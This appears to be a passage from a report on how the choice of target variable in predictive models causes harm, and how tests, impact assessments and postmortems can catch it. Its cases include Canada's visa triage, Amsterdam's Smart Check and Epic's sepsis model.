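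A team can look for such faults by testing whether something irrelevant predicts the label. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, the earlier of two answers to the same question had more votes 67.3% of the time, while the longer one had more 52.9% of the time. For patent applications, an examiner's leniency in other cases predicted the decision slightly better than simple models of the application's text, with an AU-ROC of 0.681 against at most 0.658. A model trained on votes or patent grants as a measure of quality would partly be predicting which answer was posted first or which examiner handled the application.

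Spangher and colleagues eventually withdrew the patent task because of a different leak. Each patent claim came with eight earlier documents for the model to compare it with. The document the examiner had cited was among those eight in 99.7% of positive cases and in no negative ones, so the inputs revealed the answer.

A label can also change over time while its definition stays the same. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues found that 15.6% of LendingClub's 2013 loans ended in default, compared with 23.3% of its 2016 loans. A tally by year is enough to show this, but the researchers also trained models on the 2013 loans and tested them on the 2016 ones. The models still ranked borrowers about as well, but their probabilities no longer matched the default rate, and the researchers could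 not tell why from the data.

The researchers fixed their thresholds before interpreting the results. For example, they would call the ranking stable if AU-ROC fell by less than 0.02. They also deliberately altered 1.5%, 4.6% and 9.2% of the labels to test the protocol, which detected only the larger changes. A team that finds no drift this way can therefore rule out only large drift. The protocol also does not test the definition of default, so it cannot show whether default is a good proxy for creditworthiness.

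### Comparing the people selected by trial models

To see how much the choice of target would matter in practice, the team trains one simple model per candidate target and compares the people each model ranks highest, as in the experiment with three labels for the same hospital patients.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues extend the comparison to mixtures of targets. They put each model's predictions on a common scale and combine them:

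score(x) = α₁f₁(x) + α₂f₂(x) + α₃f₃(x)

The weights α can't be negative and must add up to 1. A weight of 1 on the first model means using only the first target. Some public agencies already use combined scores like this. For example, a tool for allocating housing in Allegheny County adds up predictions of psychiatric hospital stays, jail bookings and frequent emergency visits.

Multi-target multiplicity is the extent to which decisions about people depend on the weights given to the candidate targets. Watson-Daniels and colleagues measure it as the share of people who would get a place under some weights but not others. On a public, partly synthetic version of the care-management data, the share was nearly 5%. When they compared models of nearly equal accuracy for a single target, it was between 1% and just over 2%. The comparison is rough, because the formula they cite for one target counts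 only people the original model selected, while the formula for several targets counts everyone. Even so, it suggests that a team that compares models but not targets may be neglecting the more important choice.

The researchers use the term "stable point" for a person whose result is the same under every weighting. When they selected the 10% of patients at highest risk, the same people filled more than half of the places under every weighting. A programme could enrol those patients with some confidence and have doctors review the others. But agreement among the models doesn't prove that these patients need help most, since all the candidate targets could share a fault.

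*Fairness-Aware Interactive Target Variable Definition* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2025) presents FairTargetSim, a free website that lets people make a similar comparison without writing code. It simulates a hiring algorithm. The user moves sliders to create two definitions of a "good" employee, each giving different weights to five traits, such as memory and attention. For each definition, the software applies the weights to real people's cognitive test results, labels 100 of the top 15% as good employees, and trains a model on those labels. Charts then compare the gender, age, education and nationality of the people each model would select, and the differences are often large.

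FairTargetSim picks the 100 employees partly at random, so some differences between the two models may be due to chance. A team adapting the software should run the simulation several times for each definition. The data don't include job performance, so the charts can show that the choice of definition matters but not which definition is better. Gala and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether using the site changes how people develop algorithms.

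Trial models can also give hints of bias in a single candidate target. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) proposes training a simple classifier and comparing its AU-ROC across groups, because inaccurate labels should make a group harder to predict. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) estimates label errors from disagreements between labels and a model's predictions. In one image dataset, the estimated error rates for the two groups were 13.9% and 27.2% before the researchers added artificial errors.

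These methods catch fewer errors when the model learns the errors too. In the two-group example at the start, the model reproduced the biased label perfectly, so neither method would have found anything wrong. The image researchers therefore treat their figures as signs of possible bias, not estimates of the true error rate.

### Coston's falsification test

Coston proposes a stricter test of whether a model is predicting the wrong thing. The analyst first lists one or more permitted outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the construct, and a forbidden outcome that the model should not predict, such as race or a different medical condition. A tool for diagnosing depression shouldn't mainly identify people with chronic pain, who may need different treatment.

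Some correlation with the forbidden outcome is acceptable. To pass, the model must predict the permitted outcomes better than the forbidden one:

1. Use some held-back data to convert the model's score into a probability for each outcome separately. This step is called calibration.
2. On other held-back data, calculate each person's loss for each outcome. The loss is a penalty that is larger the further the probability was from what happened.
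3. If there is one permitted outcome, subtract its loss from the forbidden outcome's loss for each person, and use a standard statistical test (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test) to check whether the differences tend to be positive.
4. If there are several permitted outcomes, rank all the losses for each person from lowest to highest. Then shuffle them many times to see how high the forbidden outcome's average rank would be by chance. With three permitted outcomes, the chance average is 2.5.
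5. If a result this favourable would be rare by chance, the model passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

The test is designed to limit the risk of passing a bad model, but a good model may fail if there is too little data. Analysts who test several models or forbidden outcomes need stricter thresholds, and should list every model and outcome before they start. Otherwise they could keep trying until something passes.

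Coston first applied the test to law school admissions. The model used applicants' entrance test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year law grades would be above the median. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed when gender was compared with these three outcomes, because gender was the worst-predicted of the four for 45.7% of people. It did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of people. A second model, trained to hide information about race, also did not pass.

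The race result is weaker evidence than it looks, because loss also depends on how common an outcome is. White people make up 93% of the data, so an uninformed guess that gives every applicant a 93% probability of being White has an average log loss of about 0.25. For first-year grades, where half the people are above the median, the best uninformed guess has a loss of about 0.69. Calibration does not remove this difference, so a model could fail the test without containing any information about race.

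This may explain why the second model failed. Its score had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, lower than its correlation with any of the permitted outcomes. The evidence of a problem is better for the first model, whose AU-ROC was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades, because AU-ROC does not depend on how common an outcome is. A better version of the test could measure how much the score reduces the loss compared with the best uninformed guess.

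Coston also tested COMPAS, with re-arrest within two years as the permitted outcome. The forbidden outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. Because there were two tests, the smaller p-value had to be no more than 0.025. The p-value was 0.0255 for race and close to 1 for age, so COMPAS passed neither test, but Coston treats both results as inconclusive. The age result probably has the same weakness as the admissions result, since people under 25 made up less than a third of even the highest-scoring quarter of defendants.

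Coston says that passing the test would not have vindicated COMPAS. A model can predict re-arrest better than it predicts age or race even if re-arrest is a poor measure of crime. The COMPAS data also have the selective labels problem, because they leave out defendants who stayed in jail. The law school data have a related problem, because a student's grades depend partly on which school they attended. The test also covers only the forbidden outcomes that somebody listed.

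When a model keeps failing despite plenty of data, Coston advises returning to problem formulation before adjusting the model. Training on a different proxy can then help show whether the first target was the problem or the whole task is unsuitable for prediction.

### Three targets for a school support programme

A fictional school district has 100 tutoring places for students who are likely to fall behind. It already provides language lessons, so it doesn't want to give students tutoring just because they are learning English. Staff suggest three targets from school records: whether a teacher referred the student for help, whether the student failed a course, and whether the student missed at least 20 days.

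For H, the district gives a reading and maths test to 400 randomly chosen students who are fluent in English and 400 who are learning it. The markers don't see names or school records. In each group, 100 students score low. Each pair of figures below gives fluent students first and English learners second.

| Check using only data | Teacher referral | Failed a course | Missed 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
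| Positive labels among low scorers | 60% / 35% | 55% / 52% | 30% / 45% |
| Positive labels among other students | 10% / 6% | 8% / 9% | 10% / 20% |
| Missing labels | None | 2% / 9% | None |
| Other faults | Students with more teachers have more chances of a referral | None found | The rate jumped when schools began counting late arrivals as absences |

Among students with equally low scores, teachers are much less likely to refer English learners than fluent students, but English learners are more likely to be absent. Course failure looks like the best target, with a gap of three points between the groups. But with only 100 low scorers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −11 to +17 points, so the district would need a larger sample to rule out a serious gap. It should also find out what happened to the English learners without grades, many of whom moved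 away during the year.

The district then trains a model on each target, using other students' records, and has each model choose 100 of the 800 tested students.

| Target of the trial model | AU-ROC for its own target | Low scorers among the 100 chosen | English learners among the 100 chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher referral | 0.84 | 60 | 30 |
| Failed a course | 0.78 | 66 | 48 |
| Missed 20 days | 0.81 | 45 | 70 |

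The same 35 students appear on all three models' lists. Another 150 appear on only one or two lists, so for 19% of the 800 students, getting a place depends on the choice of target. The model for course failure finds the most low scorers but has the lowest AU-ROC. A team that picked the target with the highest AU-ROC would have chosen teacher referral.

Finally, staff apply a version of Coston's test to the absence model, with course failure as the permitted outcome and learning English as the forbidden one.

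| Average log loss | Failed a course | Learning English |
|---|---|---|
| Best uninformed guess | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Using the absence model's score | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Reduction | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The reductions in loss show that the score contains more information about who is learning English than about who will fail a course. The model's loss is lower for course failure (0.49) than for learning English (0.66), but the same would be true of an uninformed guess, because only about 20% of students fail a course while half are learning English. The district rejects absence as a target and provisionally chooses course failure.

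### Five kinds of validity

Researchers who study measurement divide construct validity into several kinds, and the district's checks provide evidence about most of them.

| Kind of validity | Question | Evidence about course failure |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the target cover the important parts of the construct? | It omits students who barely pass, and treats failing one course the same as failing five |
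| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | More than half of low scorers failed a course, compared with fewer than a tenth of other students |
| Discriminant | Is it distinct from things it should not measure? | English learners and fluent students with similar test scores fail at similar rates |
| Predictive | Is it related to later outcomes that matter? | Not yet known, but the district could check whether earlier students who failed a course were less likely to graduate |
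| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | The trial model shows who would get places, but teachers might start failing students to get them tutoring |

Assessing content validity depends more on judgment than on statistics, so the district should ask teachers and families what the target leaves out. Consequential validity is the hardest to assess in advance, because people may change their behaviour once places depend on the target.

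Psychologists often examine convergent and discriminant validity together by measuring several traits with several methods. Two measures of the same trait should correlate even when the methods differ, and they should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits that share a method. If teachers' ratings of ability correlate more strongly with their ratings of politeness than with test scores, the ratings may mostly reflect how much teachers like a student.

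### When the second measure is also a proxy

The district's test is itself a proxy for needing help. English learners may score low because they misunderstood the questions, and then teachers could be right to refer fewer of them. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) notes that data alone can't establish label bias. Comparing referrals with test scores can therefore show that they disagree about a group, but not which is wrong.

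The district can still work out how wrong the test would have to be to explain the gap in referrals. Teachers referred 60 of 100 low-scoring fluent students and 35 of 100 low-scoring English learners. Suppose 20 of those English learners didn't need help, and teachers correctly referred none of them. The referral rate among English learners who did need help would then be 35 / 80 ≈ 44%, still well below 60%. The rates would match only if about 42 of the 100 didn't need help. Retesting some of the English learners in their first language would show whether that is plausible.

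Random error in H can also mislead, even if H is equally accurate for both groups. Someone's true need is probably closer to their group's average than a noisy measurement suggests. If r is the measure's reliability, from 0 to 1, a standard estimate is:

estimated need = r × measured need + (1 − r) × group average

Suppose two people both measure 60, but their groups average 50 and 40. With a reliability of 0.8, their estimated needs are 58 and 56. A fair label would therefore be slightly higher for the first person, and the group comparison would wrongly suggest bias. In the care-management data, this error would probably have hidden some of the bias. Black patients were sicker on average, so their true needs were probably greater than those of White patients with the same number of recorded illnesses, yet less money was spent on them.

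Errors that Y and H share are more dangerous because the two measures can agree while missing the same need, as with patients who rarely see a doctor. Two or three rough measures from different sources can therefore be more useful than one precise measure from the same records as the label.

If H is better than the label, the team should consider predicting H instead. Often it can't, because it can afford to measure H for 800 students but not for everyone the model must learn from. Measuring H on a small sample can still be enough to reject a bad target.

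Some evidence suggests that companies act on such results. *proxymate* (2026) describes software that Meta uses to compare candidate proxies with a sample of cases where the real outcome is known. The software also checks whether the sample represents the wider population and whether a proxy still works in other settings. In two reported cases, every candidate failed. Because of these results, Meta did not use a personalisation model trained on biased outcomes, and its developers tried combining several proxies. Testing changed the choice of target in these cases, although the account comes from the software's own developers and the personalisation model had apparently already been trained.

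## Impact assessments and approval reviews

Finding a fault in a target variable does little good unless someone who can redirect the project learns of it. Governments and companies try to arrange this with impact assessments, which are structured reviews of a system's likely effects, meant to be done before the system is used. Some add an approval review, in which people outside the project team decide whether the work can go ahead. The team usually fills in the assessment form, and specialists in law, privacy or statistics read it. Reviews vary widely in when they happen and how much power the readers have to refuse approval.

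### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian government departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or recommend administrative decisions about people. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, teams earn points for their answers to 65 questions about risk and 41 about steps to reduce it.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
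|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75% and Level IV to 100%. A team that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. An invented project with 90 risk points shows the effect:

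Without the deduction: 90 / 169 ≈ 53%, Level III

With the deduction: 0.85 × 90 / 169 ≈ 45%, Level II

The level determines how much scrutiny the system gets, including the type of peer review, and can also determine who has to approve the system. Under the Treasury Board's original 2019 directive, a Level IV system needed the board's approval to operate, and a Level III system needed the approval of the department's most senior official. Systems at Levels I and II needed neither. The team in the example could therefore have avoided needing the senior official's approval by improving its audit trails and privacy protections while keeping a poor target.

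Not knowing an answer can also lower the score, because the instructions tell teams to choose the lowest-scoring option when they are unsure. Teams know least at the start of a project, when the target is easiest to change. If the same team could not yet answer risk questions worth 8 points, it would score 82, or 49%, and fall into Level II without any deduction.

The timetable is good. Teams consult lawyers at the concept stage, then complete the questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. But departments have to publish only the second version, so outsiders can't see whether the first review changed anything.

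A published assessment may not identify who answered the questions. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) assessed a tool that uses rules written by officers to approve the eligibility part of routine work permit applications. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) lists the respondent as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC" and the job title as "N/A".

The published list of risk areas includes the reasons for automation, the use of protected characteristics and the quality of the data, but not why the department chose the outcome that its model predicts. Officials could explain this elsewhere on the form, but they can also answer its general questions in general terms. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance model includes a question about how officials will keep the system to the client needs they have identified.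 The officials first cite compliance with Treasury Board rules. They then add that staff manually review a random selection of claims where they expect no change in benefits, which is more useful for checking a target.

### Visitor visas and officers' past decisions

In 2018 IRCC began using machine learning to sort online applications for visitor visas from China and India. *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) describes the process, based on government documents and interviews with public servants. Rules written by experienced officers first pick out complicated cases for ordinary review. A second set of rules, which an algorithm derived from past applications, sorts the rest into three tiers.

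The software can approve the eligibility of Tier 1 applicants, such as returning visitors with a good travel history, but it cannot refuse anyone. Officers decide eligibility for Tiers 2 and 3. They also check every applicant's admissibility, including security and criminal records, and make the final decision.

Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a law firm's paraphrase of released government documents, identifies approval or refusal as the model's target variable. IRCC has described the approach only in general terms. Its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* says that a tool can scan past applications to estimate how likely an officer would be to approve a similar one. Officers have to decide whether applicants meet the legal requirements, including whether they will leave Canada when their permitted stay ends, and a past approval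 is a proxy for the right answer.

Reviewers had reason to examine the proxy closely. In a brief to a parliamentary committee, *Differential Outcomes in IRCC Decisions*, Bellissimo (2022) said that officers' biases could enter the system through the decisions used as data. The brief cites a 2021 report on focus groups with the department's employees, which described widespread internal references to certain African nations as "the dirty 30". The report doesn't show that these attitudes affected visa decisions.

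The impact assessment came too late to influence the first models. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023) gives the assessment's publication date as 21 January 2022 and its rating as Level II. By then the system had been running for almost four years. The assessment came after launch partly because the system predated the requirement. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, the department updated the two original models in January 2022 and added a third for all other countries. The assessment therefore appeared at about the time the third model launched.

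The public catalogue entry for IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) summarizes the project's purpose, which is to "streamline the eligibility assessment" for overseas applicants. The summary does not specify the outcome that the models predict.

The National Research Council, a government research body, reviewed the system before it launched and called the method "excellent" in 2018. Nalbandian points out that the government was assessing itself, and according to the catalogue entry, the review does not cover everything in the later directive. Visa officers approved each rule for sorting applications into Tier 1. A director general then approved the officers' rules and became the official decision-maker for every automatic approval of eligibility. This made the director general clearly accountable, but approving the rules is a narrower task than asking whether past decisions were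 a good target.

The public accounts also conflict about the training data. Nalbandian writes that the department took its training data from applications approved between 2015 and 2017, while Meurrens Law describes a model that learned to separate approvals from refusals. A model can't learn that distinction from approvals alone, so at least one account is probably wrong or incomplete. A published record of the model's target variable would resolve the conflict.

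Since launch, the department has checked the model every day by sending 10% of Tier 1 applications to officers, who don't know that the model has already found the applicants eligible. By February 2020, officers had agreed with 99% of the model's approvals in this sample. This is good evidence that the model rarely approves people whom officers would refuse, but weak evidence about whether the target was well chosen, because the training labels were officers' decisions.

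The sample also omits the people most likely to lose out. Suppose officers have approved 95% of qualified applicants from one group and 70% of equally qualified applicants from another. A model trained on their decisions would tend to put fewer people from the second group in Tier 1. Those it left out could never appear in a sample of Tier 1 applications, so agreement could stay at 99%. An officer might still approve their visas, but probably more slowly. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the system makes eligibility assessment 87% faster for simple cases.

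Nalbandian mentions a more independent check, in which the department tracks the "adverse behaviour" of people it has admitted. This gives some evidence of whether approvals were right, but it can't show which refusals were wrong, because the department doesn't observe how the people it refused would have behaved after admission (the selective labels problem).

### Independent challenge at banks

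American bank regulators are more specific about what a reviewer needs. SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was their main guidance on models until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. Two other regulators issued the same guidance, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew several older documents at the same time.

The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed rather than only comment.

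Under the guidance, good model development generally starts with a clear statement of purpose. Reviewers then assess and document the main modelling choices, the assumptions and the selection of data. These categories are broad enough to include the choice of target, although the guidance does not single it out. For a loan model, a reviewer could ask why the bank counts three missed payments as default instead of two, and whether that definition suits the decisions the bank will make.

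The guidance also notes that an accurate model can be risky if people misuse it. The care-management tool, which predicted cost accurately, is an example.

Banks generally complete this validation before they first use a model, which is usually after they have trained it. The guidance lets banks use a model before validation when they have an urgent business need, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. Effective challenge can start earlier, because it is supposed to run from development through monitoring.

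The guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A bank has less reason to notice a target that leads it to reject good borrowers from one group than one that leads to bad loans, because it never sees whether those borrowers would have repaid.

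### Legal duties in Europe and in American health care

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to requiring a record of the target variable. Article 10(2)(d) requires providers of high-risk systems to formulate their assumptions about the data used to develop them, particularly about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". High-risk systems include many tools for hiring, lending and deciding on public benefits. A provider that used health care costs to represent medical need would have to state that assumption.

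Annex IV lists the technical documentation that providers must prepare, including the main design choices with their rationale and "what the system is designed to optimise for". Together, the two provisions cover the target, the reasons for it and part of the gap between the target and the goal. They do not explicitly require providers to list the targets they rejected.

Providers must complete the documentation before they sell the system or put it into service, so they could write it after training. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider checks its own compliance, and authorities can ask to see the documents. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

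In the United States, the federal office that certifies health record software published a transparency rule, HTI-1, in January 2024. It requires makers of certified software to tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's purpose, its output and uses to avoid. A hospital could then see that a tool for finding sick patients predicts cost. But buyers and users get this information after the tool is built, and no official has to approve the choice of target. In December 2025, the office proposed a further rule, HTI-5, that would remove these disclosure requirements as part of a wider plan to reduce regulation.

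### Reviews that start with the idea

Under the Responsible AI Standard that Microsoft published in 2022, teams complete an impact assessment early, typically while defining a product's vision and requirements. They name the reviewers on the assessment form and must get any required approvals before development starts. A reviewer who refuses approval can prevent a team from training a model on the wrong target.

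In the accompanying template, teams describe the system's purpose and intended uses, then explain how it will solve the problem each use presents. The template includes a reminder that there may be several valid ways to do so. Teams also state what data they need and whether existing datasets are suitable. A careful team could compare possible targets in these answers, but the template has no separate entry for the target variable. Published templates and standards don't show how often reviewers refuse a project or ask for a different target.

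In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues propose that companies appoint internal auditors to follow a system through development. The auditors first review the system's intended use against the company's principles, then map the people involved, collect documents such as datasheets and model cards, test the system, and write up the risks with a plan for dealing with them. As employees, they can see early plans and internal data that outsiders rarely get. But because their employer wants to launch the product, their independence depends on whether managers accept an unwelcome finding.

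*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) is for discussions before a public agency decides whether to build an AI system. The researchers developed it with agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates in the United States. The questions cover the proposed system's goals, its social and legal effects, the limits of its data, and how the agency would govern it.

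Including frontline workers is useful because they know how the records are created. In Allegheny County, a call screener could have told developers that repeated reports sometimes come from custody disputes. The study covers the guidebook's design, so it doesn't show whether agencies that use it choose better targets. An agency also has to be willing to drop an idea its leaders like.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

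Amsterdam put unusual effort into reviewing a model before using it. City employees investigate some welfare applications that they think may be unlawful. These investigations can be unpleasant for people who are entitled to help, and the city wanted to reduce both unnecessary investigations and wrongful payments. It developed an algorithm called Smart Check to decide which applications to investigate.

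The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, explains that the model labelled each application as worth investigating or not. The model used 15 pieces of information, including some on housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The city trained it on historical data to find patterns associated with applications that had required further investigation. The target was therefore related to earlier staff judgments and was not a direct measure of fraud or entitlement to benefits.

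The city carried out a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment, an AI impact assessment and a security review, and used an ethical guide. When tests showed that the model was biased, the city revised it. According to the entry, the revised model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than employees at selecting applications to investigate.

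The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits, objected to the project before the pilot, partly because its members feared discrimination. The council could not block the project, and the city went ahead.

From April to July 2023, Smart Check assessed real applications. If it labelled one as worth investigating, an enforcement employee checked whether the label was right. A second employee then investigated, and a third decided whether to grant the benefit. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too readily.

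The pilot contradicted the earlier results. MIT Technology Review (2025), which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city found the system neither fair nor effective. According to a summary by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city abandoned the system because some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women. The register gives September 2023 as the system's end date.

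One likely reason for the difference is that historical data can make a model look better than the staff it would replace. Suppose caseworkers investigated 100 of 1,000 past applications and found problems in 40. A model then flags 100 of the same 1,000 applications, including 60 that the caseworkers investigated. If 35 of those 60 had problems, the model appears to be right 58% of the time, compared with 40% for the caseworkers. But nobody investigated the other 40 applications it flagged. If only two of those had problems, the model's true success rate is 37%. The register does not record how the city made its own comparison.

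Through the reviews before the pilot, the city found one set of biases and changed the model before any applicant was affected. The reviews did not show how the revised model would treat new applicants. A correction that balances errors in old records may not balance them among the next few hundred people who apply.

The pilot had a weakness too, since it put real applicants at risk of an unnecessary investigation. The city could have learned some of the same things by running the model silently while employees worked as usual, and by having employees investigate a small random sample. Even then, staff would have decided which flags counted as correct. The city could not have learned from either kind of trial whether "worth investigating" was the right thing to predict. In its objections, the council raised the broader question of whether the city should use such a model on people applying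 for help.

### Late reviews and paperwork

Critics often say that impact assessments come after the important decisions. Most of the deadlines do fall after a team would normally have trained its model.

| Review | Latest point for completing it | Who can stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | Before production, after a first version at the design stage | Depends on the impact level |
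| EU technical documentation | Before sale or first use | Usually the provider, or authorities afterwards |
| Bank validation | Generally before first use | The bank's management, if reviewers have enough influence |
| Microsoft's assessment | Before development starts | The required reviewers |
| Amsterdam's reviews | Before the pilot | The city |

IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* explains that Canadian departments do not have to assess tools that neither make nor recommend a decision. IRCC's system for sorting study permit applications is exempt for this reason, although sorting can affect how long applicants wait.

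Earlier reviews might catch more. Rotterdam abandoned a welfare fraud model in 2023 after journalists exposed its racial and gender biases. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified these biases before using the model, without performance figures, by examining the model's categories and the history of the Dutch welfare system. They made this argument in hindsight, though, and reviewers who didn't know what the journalists had found might have missed the same signs.

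In reply to the complaint about timing, the Treasury Board Secretariat reasonably says that risks are hard to anticipate fully during development, so departments should keep reviewing their systems. Amsterdam's experience supports this, because a review that ended at the design stage would have missed the results of the pilot. But the argument is stronger for errors in the model than for the choice of target, because Amsterdam's employees could have discussed the meaning of "worth investigating" before training anything.

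Critics also worry that filling in the forms becomes a formality. Allegheny County commissioned an ethics review and still launched its tool with a target that it later dropped. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check lists the assessments and marks the model as out of use, but still includes the claim that it can judge applications better than employees. The entry has no pilot results, although the city last updated it in September 2025, two years after the project ended.

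Bellissimo wants Canadian law to require assessments for all government uses of AI, along with external audits backed by enforcement powers. Outside reviewers would have less reason to protect a project, but they would still need to be given the right questions. The 2018 review of the visa model focused on whether the department had followed a sound machine learning process, and an independent reviewer with the same brief could have reached the same conclusion.

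The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reports that Canadian officials regard their impact assessment as a work in progress and have revised its questions and scoring several times. They could add a question about which outcomes a team considered predicting and why it chose one over the others. If departments also published the first version of each assessment alongside the final one, outsiders could see how often teams changed their targets after a review.

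## What postmortems show about target choice

When a poor target passes review, people may notice the problem only after the system is in use. Some organisations then write a postmortem, an account of what happened and why. A good one can show whether anyone had seen the problem earlier and how any warning was handled.

### How a blameless postmortem works

Software engineers mostly write postmortems about outages. In a conference talk, Medrano Llama (2022) showed Google's sample postmortem, which describes an invented 66-minute failure of a Shakespeare search engine. It has a summary and lists the impact (an estimated 1.21 billion lost queries), the root causes and the follow-up work. The causes were unusually heavy traffic and a software fault that used up the servers' resources.

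Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes a "blameless" approach, in which writers identify what contributed to a failure without accusing any person or team. If an engineer deletes the wrong database, the writers ask why one command could delete it. The idea is that people who expect punishment will hide what they know. In a second chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, Google says that in its experience a truly blameless culture produces more reliable systems. Google is judging its own practice here, without comparing it with that of firms that work differently.

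Blameless postmortems suit target choice because people who pick a poor target often have ordinary reasons for it. Investigators writing one about the care-management tool would ask why cost had seemed a sensible target, and would soon find the industry benchmark that rewarded accurate cost predictions.

A poorly chosen target may not prompt anyone to write a postmortem. Google advises teams to decide in advance which events require one, and common choices are downtime, data loss, an emergency rollback, a slow repair and a monitoring failure. The GPT-4o update led to a rollback, but the care-management tool ran normally for years and predicted cost well, so it probably would not have met these criteria. Google also lets anyone with a stake in an event request a postmortem, and a team could add the "reason to reconsider" in its target record to its list of triggers.

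### How incident databases file a wrong target

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI. Software has sorted many of its entries into risk categories, and it put two cases of a poor target in different categories. *Incident 124*, on the care-management tool, is under "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", and *Incident 123*, on a model for predicting sepsis, is under "lack of capability or robustness". Both entries give the timing of the risk as "post-deployment", although the developers chose the targets before training. The OECD's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Algorithm Fails to Accurately Detect Deadly Infections in Hospitals* (2021) also treats the sepsis case as one of poor accuracy.

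The AI Incident Database has a second scheme, *GMF*, for technical causes. The most common causes marked as known are generalisation failure (68 incidents), unsafe exposure or access (47) and lack of transparency (42). A wrong target is not among the most-used labels, though a rarer label for it may exist because annotators can add new ones. Annotators also work mainly from news stories, and Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an incident.

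A smaller collection, *Full description of the incident*, has a suitable category, for an algorithm that uses "an insufficient stand-in for its target data". The larger database has none, so a researcher would have to read its reports one by one to count wrong targets.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software, released a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients for their risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

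According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's label counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Both the diagnosis and the onset time depend on somebody noticing the illness, and "we know that clinicians miss sepsis," said Karandeep Singh, one of the university's researchers.

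In 2021 Andrew Wong, Singh and others published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. They defined sepsis by clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The AU-ROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to a summary by NHLBI, a US government research institute, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly, the group an alert could have helped most.

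In MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find* (2021), Wong said that the model had learned "which patients will be billed for sepsis". Epic replied that the study ignored the tuning hospitals do before using the model, and pointed to research in Colorado in which the model had beaten the existing warning score. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis; the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

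In a later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) asked whether the model could warn clinicians of anything they didn't already suspect. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and progressively removed the later predictions.

| Predictions included | AU-ROC | Share of flagged stays with sepsis | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
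|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before any sign that clinicians suspected it | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so flagging patients at random would have done about as well as the model in the last row. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

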